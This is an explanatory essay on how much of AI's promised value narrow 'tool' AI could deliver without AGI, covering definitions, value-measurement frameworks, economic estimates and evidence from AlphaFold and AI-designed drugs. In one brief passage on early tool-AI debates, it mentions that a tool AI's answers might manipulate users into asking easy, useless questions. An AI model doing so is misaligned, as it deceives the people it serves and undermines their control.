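# How much of AI's promised value narrow tools could deliver

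## The claim that narrow AI is enough, and what its terms mean

A narrow, or specialized, artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or works in one bounded domain, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or forecasting river floods. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a very wide range of tasks without being rebuilt. Several companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is autonomous, general and at least as capable as human experts. Some researchers and campaigners want them to stop short of AGI, mainly because they doubt that anyone could control it. They also argue that the world would lose fairly little by stopping, since more limited systems could deliver most of the cures, clean energy, growth and security that people hope to get from AI.

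The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes one of the strongest versions of this claim in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), under the heading "Tool AI can yield (almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". By tool AI he means AI that remains an instrument under human control. He writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" if we hold AI back from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. He supports the heading with a few paragraphs of argument and does not try to add up the benefits of tool AI or of AGI.

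Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk to which Aguirre also belongs. He has made much the same case at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. In November 2024 he told the audience that AGI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* reported, and the institute later posted the talk as *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI* (2024). His 2025 talk was called "The 95% AI". According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, an AI-generated summary of the talk, the figure refers to the 95% of Americans who, Tegmark said, prefer AI tools that solve problems to a superintelligence that could make humanity obsolete. It does not measure the share of AI's benefits that tools could deliver.

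### Earlier versions of the claim

The phrase "tool AI" is older than this campaign, and at first it had little to do with narrowness. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it in a 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn and developed it in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Writers generally applied the term to AGI, according to the entry *Tool AI* on the forum LessWrong, so Karnofsky was proposing to give up independent action but keep the breadth. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied a month later that such a tool would raise many of the same problems of specification and safety. Gwern gives examples of these problems, including that answers might manipulate users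 into asking easy and useless questions, and that people can misuse even a tool that works as intended.

In the last chapter of his book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed building "domain expert" AI instead of AGI, and wrote that it could bring most conceivable benefits. By his test, a system is specific to a domain if nobody can switch it to another domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will not learn to sort mail no matter how often someone demonstrates it, whereas an average person can work as a cook and then, after some training, as a driver. Yampolskiy was still urging a turn to narrow AI in an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026).

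Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), gave up less than either of them. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that together amount to general intelligence. According to the EA Forum entry on his "comprehensive AI services" view, agents are one class of product among others, and progress does not depend on them. Aguirre borrows the idea when he suggests building composite systems from parts that are each far from AGI.

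In 2023 Karl von Wendt argued for shifting development from general intelligence to powerful narrow AI, at least until someone can show how to align a superintelligence with human values. He acknowledged, more openly than most, that a superintelligence would combine the abilities of every narrow system and could very likely do things that no network of them could. He also thought that interacting narrow systems might together come to behave like an AGI.

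Some researchers favor specialization for reasons other than fear. Machine Learning Times describes a proposal for the industry to drop AGI as its goal and aim for systems that learn to exceed humans at one task at a time. The researchers behind it argue, in part, that human intelligence is itself not very general. They would still train systems on massive data, much as developers train language models, and then adapt them to specific problems.

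### Three properties and four test cases

Aguirre's definitions are the most usable of these because he ties them to proposed rules. He describes AI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is strong when a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or when someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong when a system has a wide scope, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Intelligence, by which Aguirre means capability, is strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model. AGI has all three properties in strong form, and tool AI lacks at least one of them. Under the proposed rules, a system with one strong property might need a safety case, which is a documented argument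 that its risks are acceptable. A system with two would need a safety case and independent audits, and a system with all three would need advance approval and guaranteed limits on the harm it could do.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts with little human direction. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy and generality as matters of degree and grade real systems on them, which helps when a yes or no is too crude. The table rates four systems on Aguirre's properties. Some of the ratings are his own, and the others apply his criteria.

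| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Narrow? | Tool AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (predicts protein structures) | weak | weak | strong | yes | yes |
| Self-driving car | strong | weak | depends on how reliably it drives | yes | yes, for Aguirre and Tegmark; no, on Karnofsky's example |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | weak | strong | weak in GPT-4, strong in some later models | no | yes, while it stays passive |
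| GPT-Rosalind (life-sciences research) | moderate | disputed | strong on some tasks | disputed | probably |

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold clearly counts as narrow AI, which may be why advocates mention it so often. By Aguirre's figure, it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. Neither fact shows how much it has helped medicine.

A self-driving car is narrow but highly autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's car at level 4 for autonomy and level 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 for autonomy and level 3 for generality. Tegmark counts self-driving cars as tools. Karnofsky's idea of a tool would exclude them, because in his example, Google Maps, the user does the driving. Aguirre can include them because he has a different requirement for autonomous systems. He asks for a guarantee that limits their scope of action, with a stated probability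 of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

The chatbot is the opposite case. It is as general as anything on the market, so no strict definition of "narrow" could include it, but if it only answers questions, a person still decides what to do with the answers. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes when developers add tools, memory or reasoning, even if the underlying model stays the same. Aguirre allows for this by calling a system passive only if it would remain so "even under modest modification". He concedes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. By his criteria, a strong chatbot may therefore count as a tool only until someone writes the software that lets it act.

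GPT-Rosalind is harder to classify. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched it in April 2026 as a model for biology and drug discovery, and since September has offered it worldwide to organizations that pass a review. Its purpose is limited to those fields, but its work within them is open-ended. It can review literature, plan experiments, analyze data and use scientific databases over many steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it beat the company's general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. On an RNA prediction task from the company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. The announcement does not name the model that the developers started from.

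That system is narrow in its market but probably not by Yampolskiy's test, because a model that can read papers, plan experiments and operate software would seem to need little redesign to do the same in, say, materials science. The result on the 11 tasks also suggests that specialization added to an already broad ability without replacing it. Aguirre anticipates designs of this kind. He imagines a developer spending half a computing budget on general training and the other half on a few specialties, which would produce superhuman skill in a small area backed by near-human general intelligence. He considers that acceptable, but someone who wanted to forbid general-purpose models altogether would have to object, since half the budget goes to building one.

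### Two policies under one slogan

"Narrow" limits one property, generality, while "tool" limits the combination of three. Two people can therefore agree that we do not need AGI but have quite different laws in mind. A strict narrow-only law would permit only specialized systems, which would take today's chatbots off the market or at least halt their successors. A looser law would permit anything short of the full combination, including chatbots. Aguirre favors the looser approach, since his definition of tool AI includes general-purpose models that perform at the level of ordinary people. His proposed hard cap on training, 10^27 arithmetic operations, was higher than any existing system had used when he wrote in March 2025.

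The difference also affects which evidence supports each policy. To show how much is available without AGI, Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks existing models could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody ever trained a bigger one. But Webb is talking about GPT-4 and Claude, which are general-purpose models, so his claim, if right, supports only the looser policy. AlphaFold's success supports both policies, whereas successes by a general agent that works unsupervised at expert level support neither and are a measure of what both would give up.

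### The argument in four premises

Advocates rarely set the argument out in steps. Put together from what they write, it seems to need these:

1. The benefits that people most want from AI are bounded problems, which specialized systems can solve.
2. People equipped with such tools can do the rest of the work.
3. Whatever is lost without AGI is small, or arrives later instead of never.
4. The risk avoided is worth more than the loss.

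Aguirre thinks specialized systems can solve bounded problems because of how developers train them. Developers define a numerical score for a task and adjust the network until the score improves. He argues that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, someone can probably construct such a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. This is plausible, and results in games, speech and images support it. The difficulty is that the argument covers only well-defined tasks. Protein structure prediction qualifies because researchers can score a predicted shape by comparing it with a measured one. Curing Alzheimer's disease has no such score, so somebody first has to break it down into pieces that do, and it is not obvious that a specialized system could do that. Driving complicates the argument further. Aguirre notes that it is nominally a narrow task and that small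 AI systems do it fairly well, but that driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world.

Whether narrow AI is enough also depends on what people want. Aguirre lists nine things that those pursuing superintelligence hope for. He accepts three as likely to be strongly good: cures for many or all diseases, an end to aging, and new energy sources such as fusion. He regards four more, among them molecular manufacturing and mind uploading, as both promising and dangerous. He treats the other two, superhuman advice and planning, largely as ways of handing decisions to machines. Readers who badly want something from the last two groups will find "(almost) everything" somewhat overstated.

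Aguirre suggests that people can do the rest. He says better nuclear physics does not require AI to be a nuclear physicist, because "we have those". Dario Amodei takes nearly the opposite view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and once worked as a biologist. He writes that people should think of AI in biology as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including designing experiments, directing them and inventing new methods. He complains that they persistently see it as a method of data analysis. The system he has in mind would have all three of Aguirre's properties. It would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and work alone for days or weeks, in millions of copies.

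Amodei's reason is that talent is scarce. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year of the kind that opens up a field, such as a new way to edit genes or measure cells, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Scientists had known about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR gene editing since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. If he is right, a tool that still relies on people for ingenuity would not relieve the main shortage.

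Amodei says these numbers are his own guesses, and his company sells general-purpose models. He acknowledges that AI companies praising AI can sound like propagandists. He also notes that cells grow at their own speed, trials on humans take years, good data is scarce, and more intelligence does not remove these obstacles quickly. To the extent that these obstacles limit the speed of research, the virtual biologist would wait for results as a human biologist does, and would have less of an advantage over a human with good tools. So the dispute is largely about how much of the delay in research comes from a lack of good ideas and how much from slow experiments.

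Some of the virtual biologist's work may not require autonomy. Amodei allows that it could tell humans which experiments to run. A general model that proposes experiments for scientists to choose from and carry out would be legal under the looser policy if it stayed passive, but illegal under the strict one.

Aguirre concedes most on the premise about small or delayed losses. "Yes, it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases," he writes, and he calls this "a real cost". Some people who would have lived to receive an earlier cure will die before a later one arrives. He replies that humanity can wait for a safe version of AGI and still collect nearly all the gains, which holds better for humanity as a whole than for people who are already ill.

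The final premise can support the argument even if the others are weak. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely enough could accept that narrow tools would deliver only a third of the benefits and still refuse to build AGI. Aguirre uses the premise this way when he says that the best medical advances would be of little use after a global war or the collapse of society. But a narrow-only policy would still leave some of the danger from AI. Narrow tools could help someone make chemical weapons, flood public debate with machines posing as people, or put large numbers of people out of work. Aguirre discusses each of these risks at some length, and he answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether we could manage such tools.

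## What a "share of the value" could mean and how it could be measured

Anyone who says that narrow tools would deliver almost everything, or only a third, of what general AI promises is stating a fraction. Three imagined worlds are enough to write it down. Let V_0 be the value of a world with neither kind of AI, V_N the value of a world with narrow systems only, and V_G the value of a world with general AI, which would have narrow systems as well. Then:

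share = (V_N − V_0) / (V_G − V_0)

Subtracting V_0 matters because medicine and the economy would keep improving without AI. Suppose the worlds with no AI, only narrow AI, and general AI score 100, 130 and 160 on some scale. The narrow-only world then scores 81% as high as the world with general AI, but narrow systems' share of the value is only half, because they supply 30 of the 60 points that AI adds.

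The share also depends on which version of the law is meant. The strict version leaves chatbots out of V_N, while the looser, tool-AI version includes every general model that stays passive, so the share should be higher under the looser one.

### Three worlds that nobody can observe

We can no longer observe a world without AI, because narrow systems are already in everyday use. *If We Succeed*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), lists several, including route-finding for GPS navigation, spam filters, credit card fraud detection and the software that checks chip designs before production. To find V_0, somebody would have to work out how the world would have managed without such systems.

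V_N would differ from the value of today's narrow tools, because a ban on general AI would change how much people invest in them. In his chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre expects companies to move their resources into making smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialized, which would raise V_N. But Russell thinks the prospect of general-purpose AI drives the massive investment, and some of that money might leave the field if the prospect disappeared.

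V_G is the hardest of the three to measure, because most of it lies in the future. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1% to 30%. By 2035 the extremes differ by close to a quadrillion dollars, more than ten years of current world output. It may also be unclear when V_G begins. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could tell at once that they had succeeded. Evaluators also disagree about how to score generality. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to a test that gives processing speed the same weight as long-term memory storage, because a system can still learn if it is slow, but not if it retains nothing.

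If V_G includes the chance of a catastrophe, it could fall below V_0, which would make the fraction negative and meaningless. It seems better to define V_G as the value of general AI that turns out well and to weigh the risk separately.

### Four yardsticks

Company revenue is the easiest measure to find and probably the worst. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) instead estimated consumer surplus, the value users get beyond the price they pay. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users of tools like ChatGPT and Claude whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They fitted a demand curve to the proportion who accepted each amount, and the area under it came to $124.50 a month for the average user, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The leading companies'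 consumer revenue, even worldwide, was about $14.2 billion in 2025. The researchers compare this gap with the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technologies.

Most of the $172 billion comes from a minority of users who would be very reluctant to give up the tools. Half the users would have given them up for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. If every user valued them at $11, the total would be roughly $16 billion. The answers were hypothetical, since nobody actually lost access. By July 2026 the estimate had grown to $183 billion because of new users, although the average valuation had slipped a little since March (Nguyen, *What is generative AI worth?*).

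The same survey would be hard to run for narrow AI. A patient cannot put a price on the protein-structure program that helped chemists design her drug, and few people know what software protects their credit card. A share based on such surveys would understate the value of narrow tools because the people who benefit from them seldom see them.

Gross domestic product (GDP) has a different bias. Nguyen points out that improvements in health, safety and the environment often do not show up in it, and that accidents and natural disasters can raise it through spending on repairs. A good flood warning could save lives and belongings but slightly lower GDP. Counting healthy years of life would include the lives saved but almost nothing of what AI does in offices.

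Suppose narrow tools could cure a disease that mostly affects retired people, and general AI could do that and also automate most office work. The narrow tools' share of the value would be close to 100% if measured in healthy years, but might be close to zero if measured in GDP. Some of the disagreement over narrow AI comes from using different measures, with one side thinking of cures and the other of growth, though Amodei, who wants general AI, also puts health at the top of his list.

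### Delay, joint value and credit

Aguirre replies to the charge of lost benefits that most of them would only come later. The share that narrow tools deliver then depends on when one stops counting. Suppose a cure saves one million lives a year and arrives in 10 years with general AI but in 15 with narrow tools. After 20 years, narrow tools have saved five million lives and general AI ten million, a share of 50%. After 100 years, the totals are 85 million and 90 million, a share of 94%, even though five million people died because of the delay. Economists usually give future benefits less weight. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the share is 78% if the cure goes on saving lives indefinitely, though whether to discount lives at all is controversial.

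Delay can be expensive when value is measured in money. Russell imagines general-purpose AI raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that people in a rich country would consider respectable. This would increase world GDP almost tenfold, and he estimates the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion, again using a 5% discount rate. If the technology is phased in over ten years, the value falls to $9.4 quadrillion, and over twenty years to $6.8 quadrillion, about half. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated what it would be worth for AI agents to become able to replicate themselves one year sooner. The median estimate was 60% of a year's GDP, but the middle 90% of his simulations ranged from 20% to 380%.

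A different problem arises when a narrow tool and an agent are worth more together than separately, because the tool's share then depends on which is counted first. For example, the tool might be worth 10 on its own and the agent 20, but the two together 60, perhaps because the agent can run the tool thousands of times and follow up the results. The tool's share is 10 of the 60, or 17%, if it is counted first, but 67% if it is counted last, because it is then credited with the 40 that the agent could not have produced alone. Game theorists often average over the possible orders, which gives 42%.

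The relevant figure for a narrow-only policy is 17%, because the law would leave the tool without the agent. The 67% measures what a world with agents would lose if its narrow tools disappeared. Success stories from laboratories that use both can easily mislead, because people cite the tool's value alongside an agent as evidence of what it could do alone.

It can also be unclear which system to credit for a benefit. Suppose an engineer uses a general model to write and debug a narrow program that detects cracks in bridges. The safer bridges could be credited to either system. One way to decide is to ask what she would have done without the general model. If she would have needed two years instead of two months, the general model contributed 22 months of safer bridges. If she would never have finished, it contributed the whole benefit. The looser policy largely avoids this problem because,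 unlike the strict policy, it would let her keep a model that only answers questions.

Business surveys have the same problem. In *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025), the consultancy BCG attributes 17% of AI's total value in 2025 to agents and expects 29% by 2028. BCG defines agentic AI as combining predictive and generative capabilities, so the value of a sales-forecasting model, which is narrow on any definition, presumably counts toward the agents' share once somebody builds the model into an agent.

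### Two near attempts

Nobody appears to have estimated the share for AGI directly. Calculating something like it from the numbers in two studies gives about 1% for one and about 80% for the other.

The lower figure comes from Sytsma. He simulated an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times with varying assumptions, both with AI that assists humans ("Tool World") and with AI that can replace them ("Agent World"). Average GDP in 2045 is 1.03 times the no-AI level in Tool World and 3.68 times that level in Agent World, so the formula gives 0.03 divided by 2.68, or about 1%. With average annual growth rates (1.8% without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World), it gives 5%. With median growth rates, which a few simulations with explosive growth cannot distort, it gives 7%.

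Much of this follows from how Sytsma set up the model, as he acknowledges. Human population limits growth in Tool World by definition, and AI helps only by making human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive. He describes Tool World as a world of narrow, specialized systems, but his equations separate AI that assists from AI that works independently. Tool World therefore excludes a driverless truck, which even a strict narrow-only law would permit, and includes a chatbot that helps a chemist. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe, and he presents the two worlds as extremes rather than forecasts. He grades his inputs from "well-established" to "pure speculation". The input that best predicts the gap between the worlds is the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing can support, which he lists among those with no direct evidence.

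The higher figure comes from McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), which estimated that non-generative AI and analytics could be worth $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion, and that 63 uses of generative AI would add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. If non-generative AI and analytics stand in for narrow systems, the narrow share of the combined value is between 71% and 87%. Including general gains in office work raises the estimate for generative AI to between $6.1 trillion and $7.9 trillion, which lowers the narrow share to between 58% and 74%.

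These shares are high mainly because McKinsey compared older, non-generative AI with the chatbots of 2023, which were far from AGI. But the two studies' estimates for the tools also differ. McKinsey's range for non-generative AI is 11% to 18% of a world economy of about $100 trillion, several times the 3% that tools add in Sytsma's model. McKinsey's estimate is generous because it adds up what companies could gain if they adopted everything.

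### How strong the evidence is

In roughly descending order of strength, the debate draws on randomized trials, natural experiments, market data, growth models, scenario estimates and expert assertion.

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign who gets a tool and then compare the two groups. In a natural experiment, the groups arise some other way, such as when a company introduces software in one office before another, and researchers have to argue that the groups were otherwise alike. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, reports that studies of these kinds and large surveys now cover generative AI in customer support, programming, legal analysis, writing and education. Such studies can measure what one tool adds in one setting, which is a small part of V_N − V_0, or of the tool-AI version of it when the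 tool is a chatbot. They cannot measure V_G, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a world with AGI.

Market data record what people did with their own money, but they miss the surplus and seldom separate narrow from general systems. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues was designed to measure the surplus, though its evidence is slightly weaker in one respect because the choices were hypothetical. Self-reports deserve less trust. Eight in ten respondents to the survey in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said that AI had improved their own productivity, but these were their own judgments rather than measurements.

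Growth models can describe worlds that do not exist yet, and modelers have to state their assumptions so that others can change them. The results vary enormously with those assumptions. In the economist Daron Acemoglu's model, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, AI raises total factor productivity (output growth that extra workers and capital do not explain) by less than 0.66% over ten years. In Sytsma's model, agents more than triple the size of the economy in twenty years.

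Scenario estimates by agencies and consultancies rank lower because they usually describe potential value under assumptions that are harder for outsiders to check. They can also combine different technologies in one figure. McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* has a midpoint scenario in which AI agents and robots bring the US about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030, but that total doesn't show how much would come from robots built for one job.

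The central claims on both sides rest on expert assertion, the weakest kind of evidence here. Aguirre gives no figures for his claim that little would be lost, and Russell only asserts that general-purpose AI would do much more good than any set of narrow systems could. Russell puts V_G in the quadrillions but gives no figure for V_N.

Several steps in the argument for narrow AI depend on judgment or guesswork. Trials can test whether a tool solves a particular bounded problem, but the claim that most of what people want from AI consists of such problems is a judgment. So is the expectation that money and talent would move into narrow tools after a ban. Nobody has measured how many years later the major cures would come without AGI, and Amodei's tenfold speed-up in discoveries is a guess. It is just as uncertain whether some benefits would stay out of reach forever for people with good tools.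 The case for giving up any benefits depends on the probability that AGI would end in catastrophe, which is also a matter of expert opinion.

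## Medicine: drug discovery, screening and diagnosis

Aguirre and Amodei both rank cures near the top of AI's possible benefits. Medicine is also one of the few fields where the evidence includes large randomized trials, because regulators require them for drugs and some researchers have also run them on software. Most of the systems below, from protein-structure predictors to programs that read mammograms, would be legal even under a strict law that allowed only narrow AI.

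A new drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the protein and changes what it does, and they test it in cells and animals. Clinical trials follow. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

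### What AlphaFold changed

A protein's shape helps explain what it does and where a drug might attach to it. Before AlphaFold, researchers had to find each shape by experiment, which could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In five decades they had solved about 130,000, less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they knew. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes at once.

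Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated AlphaFold's release as a natural experiment. They first measured how often laboratories uploaded experimentally determined structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and found that the rate hardly changed. More than 60% of the structures uploaded near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Researchers also shifted only slightly toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. Its average confidence score for the proteins they chose fell by one point, against a standard deviation of more than ten.

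Some of this may be habit, since structural biologists may prefer, as Hill and Stein point out, to keep doing what they trained for. But Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 structures by Terwilliger and colleagues, who estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places "very confidently" are meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a chemist may need the shape it takes with a particular drug attached.

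Researchers used the predictions, largely to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of determining a protein's structure, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. They can take a shortcut by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, but before 2021 someone had to have already solved that structure. Researchers were about 40 percentage points less likely to use the shortcut for proteins without a solved relative. By the end of the sample, the gap had fallen below ten points, and more than half of the shortcuts for these proteins started from an AlphaFold prediction.

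To look for effects beyond structural biology, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% were already solved, meaning they had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little to what researchers knew about them but a great deal to what they knew about the rest. Hill and Stein assumed that without AlphaFold, research on the two groups would have kept growing at similar rates after 2021. Publications about the unsolved proteins instead rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. The estimate falls to between 7% and 17% if a protein also counts as solved when a fairly distant relative has a structure. Because the measure is relative, some of the rise could be work that moved from solved to unsolved proteins rather than extra work.

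In the same comparison, Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug research toward the unsolved proteins. They measured this by counting published tests of whether candidate molecules act on a given protein. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies often keep such tests private. A shortage of possible targets does not seem to explain the lack of a shift. A US government program estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these. Hill and Stein speculate that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to start drug research. Researchers must also establish what an unfamiliar protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals.

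Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) reached more positive conclusions in *AI in Science*, a Google DeepMind-funded study for the Innovation Growth Lab. They traced citations through 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures, and compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, but published only slightly more (2.5% more for individual researchers and 5.1% more for laboratories).

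AlphaFold's applied results are mixed. Papers linked to it were twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, but researchers who adopted it saw no increase in clinical citations of their work as a whole. Patents were 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to cite the papers and researchers that built on AlphaFold. Other recent advances in the field, including some that used no AI, showed a similar increase.

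Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who adopted AlphaFold submitted nearly 50% more experimental structures, while Hill and Stein found that the total number submitted did not change. The findings probably differ because the busiest laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. Hill and Stein mention research by Yu which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce the effect of such differences, but matching cannot remove differences that the data do not record. Hill and Stein's count is the better guide for the field as a whole.

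AlphaFold is good evidence for the first premise of the case for narrow AI, that specialized systems can solve bounded problems, but weaker evidence for the second, that people with such tools can do the remaining work. People have been doing some of that work through basic research on neglected proteins. But after three years, the new structures had not led to a visible increase in early drug research, let alone in treatments.

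### Finding targets and designing molecules

Choosing a drug target is harder to turn into a bounded problem than predicting a protein's shape, because there is no large set of known answers to learn from. Researchers can find out whether blocking a protein helps patients only by blocking it in patients, and they have done this for few proteins.

Specialized software can still narrow the list of possible drug targets. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, has a program called PandaOmics that combines models trained on biological data with text-mining of publications and grants. For idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs, it ranked a protein called TNIK as the top target. Researchers already knew TNIK as a possible cancer target, so the new idea was the link to fibrosis.

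A second system then designed a drug, rentosertib, to block TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the software used the structure of one region of the protein to generate molecules that could form hydrogen bonds there, with a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a candidate.

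Insilico takes an average of 13 months, across all its projects, to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, according to *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account of the drug. The paper compares this with an industry average of two and a half to four years, which would mean a saving of 17 to 35 months. Such comparisons can overstate the software's contribution. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review article, discusses an earlier, widely cited case in which an AI system designed molecules against a protein called DDR1. Critics objected that the system relied on a lot of existing knowledge about what binds to DDR1, and that the quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

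Antibiotics suit the approach better because researchers can test thousands of compounds on bacteria, see which ones stop growth, and train a model on the results. These tests provide the kind of numerical score that Aguirre's argument requires and that Alzheimer's disease lacks. A neural network trained to predict antibacterial activity picked halicin out of large collections of compounds, which the same review considers a methodologically cleaner demonstration.

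### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) is an early count of results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, which the paper reports as a success rate of 80–90%, well above the historical average. Only 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2, about the same rate as for other drugs, though with ten molecules the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Bilodeau's July 2026 overview similarly describes an advantage in phase 1 that may not last into later trials.

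A plausible reason for the pattern is that phase 2 tests more than phase 1 does. Success in phase 1 depends mostly on how the body absorbs, breaks down and tolerates a molecule, which a model can learn from chemists' decades of measurements. Phase 2 also tests the idea behind the drug, so even a well-designed molecule will fail if its target has little to do with the disease.

To see how much the phase 1 advantage would matter if it were real, suppose that 50% of ordinary drugs pass phase 1, 30% of those pass phase 2, and half of the remainder pass phase 3 and win approval. The table shows what happens to 2,000 candidates, first at these rates and then with an improvement in one phase.

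| | Enter phase 1 | Enter phase 2 | Enter phase 3 | Approved | Phase 2 trials per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drugs | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 6.7 |
| Phase 1 success raised to 85% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 510 | 255 | 6.7 |
| Phase 2 success raised to 51% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 510 | 255 | 3.9 |

Raising phase 1 success from 50% to 85% would multiply approvals by 1.7, provided that the later success rates hold. But it would also mean paying for 70% more phase 2 trials, most of which would fail, and no trial would be shorter. The same proportional gain in phase 2 would produce as many drugs, with far fewer failing in trials on patients. The increase in approvals also depends on the starting rate. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes an FDA figure of about 70% for drugs that move on from phase 1, and going from 70% to 85% would raise approvals by only about a fifth.

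Rentosertib is the best test so far of using AI to choose both a drug's target and its molecule. In its phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally declines in this disease. According to *AI Meets IPF*, it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

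A rise is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the decline, but the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference between the groups of about 119 mL, with a range of −11 to 249 mL, so chance could just about explain it. The trial mainly tested safety and was too short to show whether patients live longer.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in phase 3, and called this the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as driven by generative AI, since AIAIAI.FYI also lists an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines "optimized using AI" and that reached its first phase 3 patient in January.

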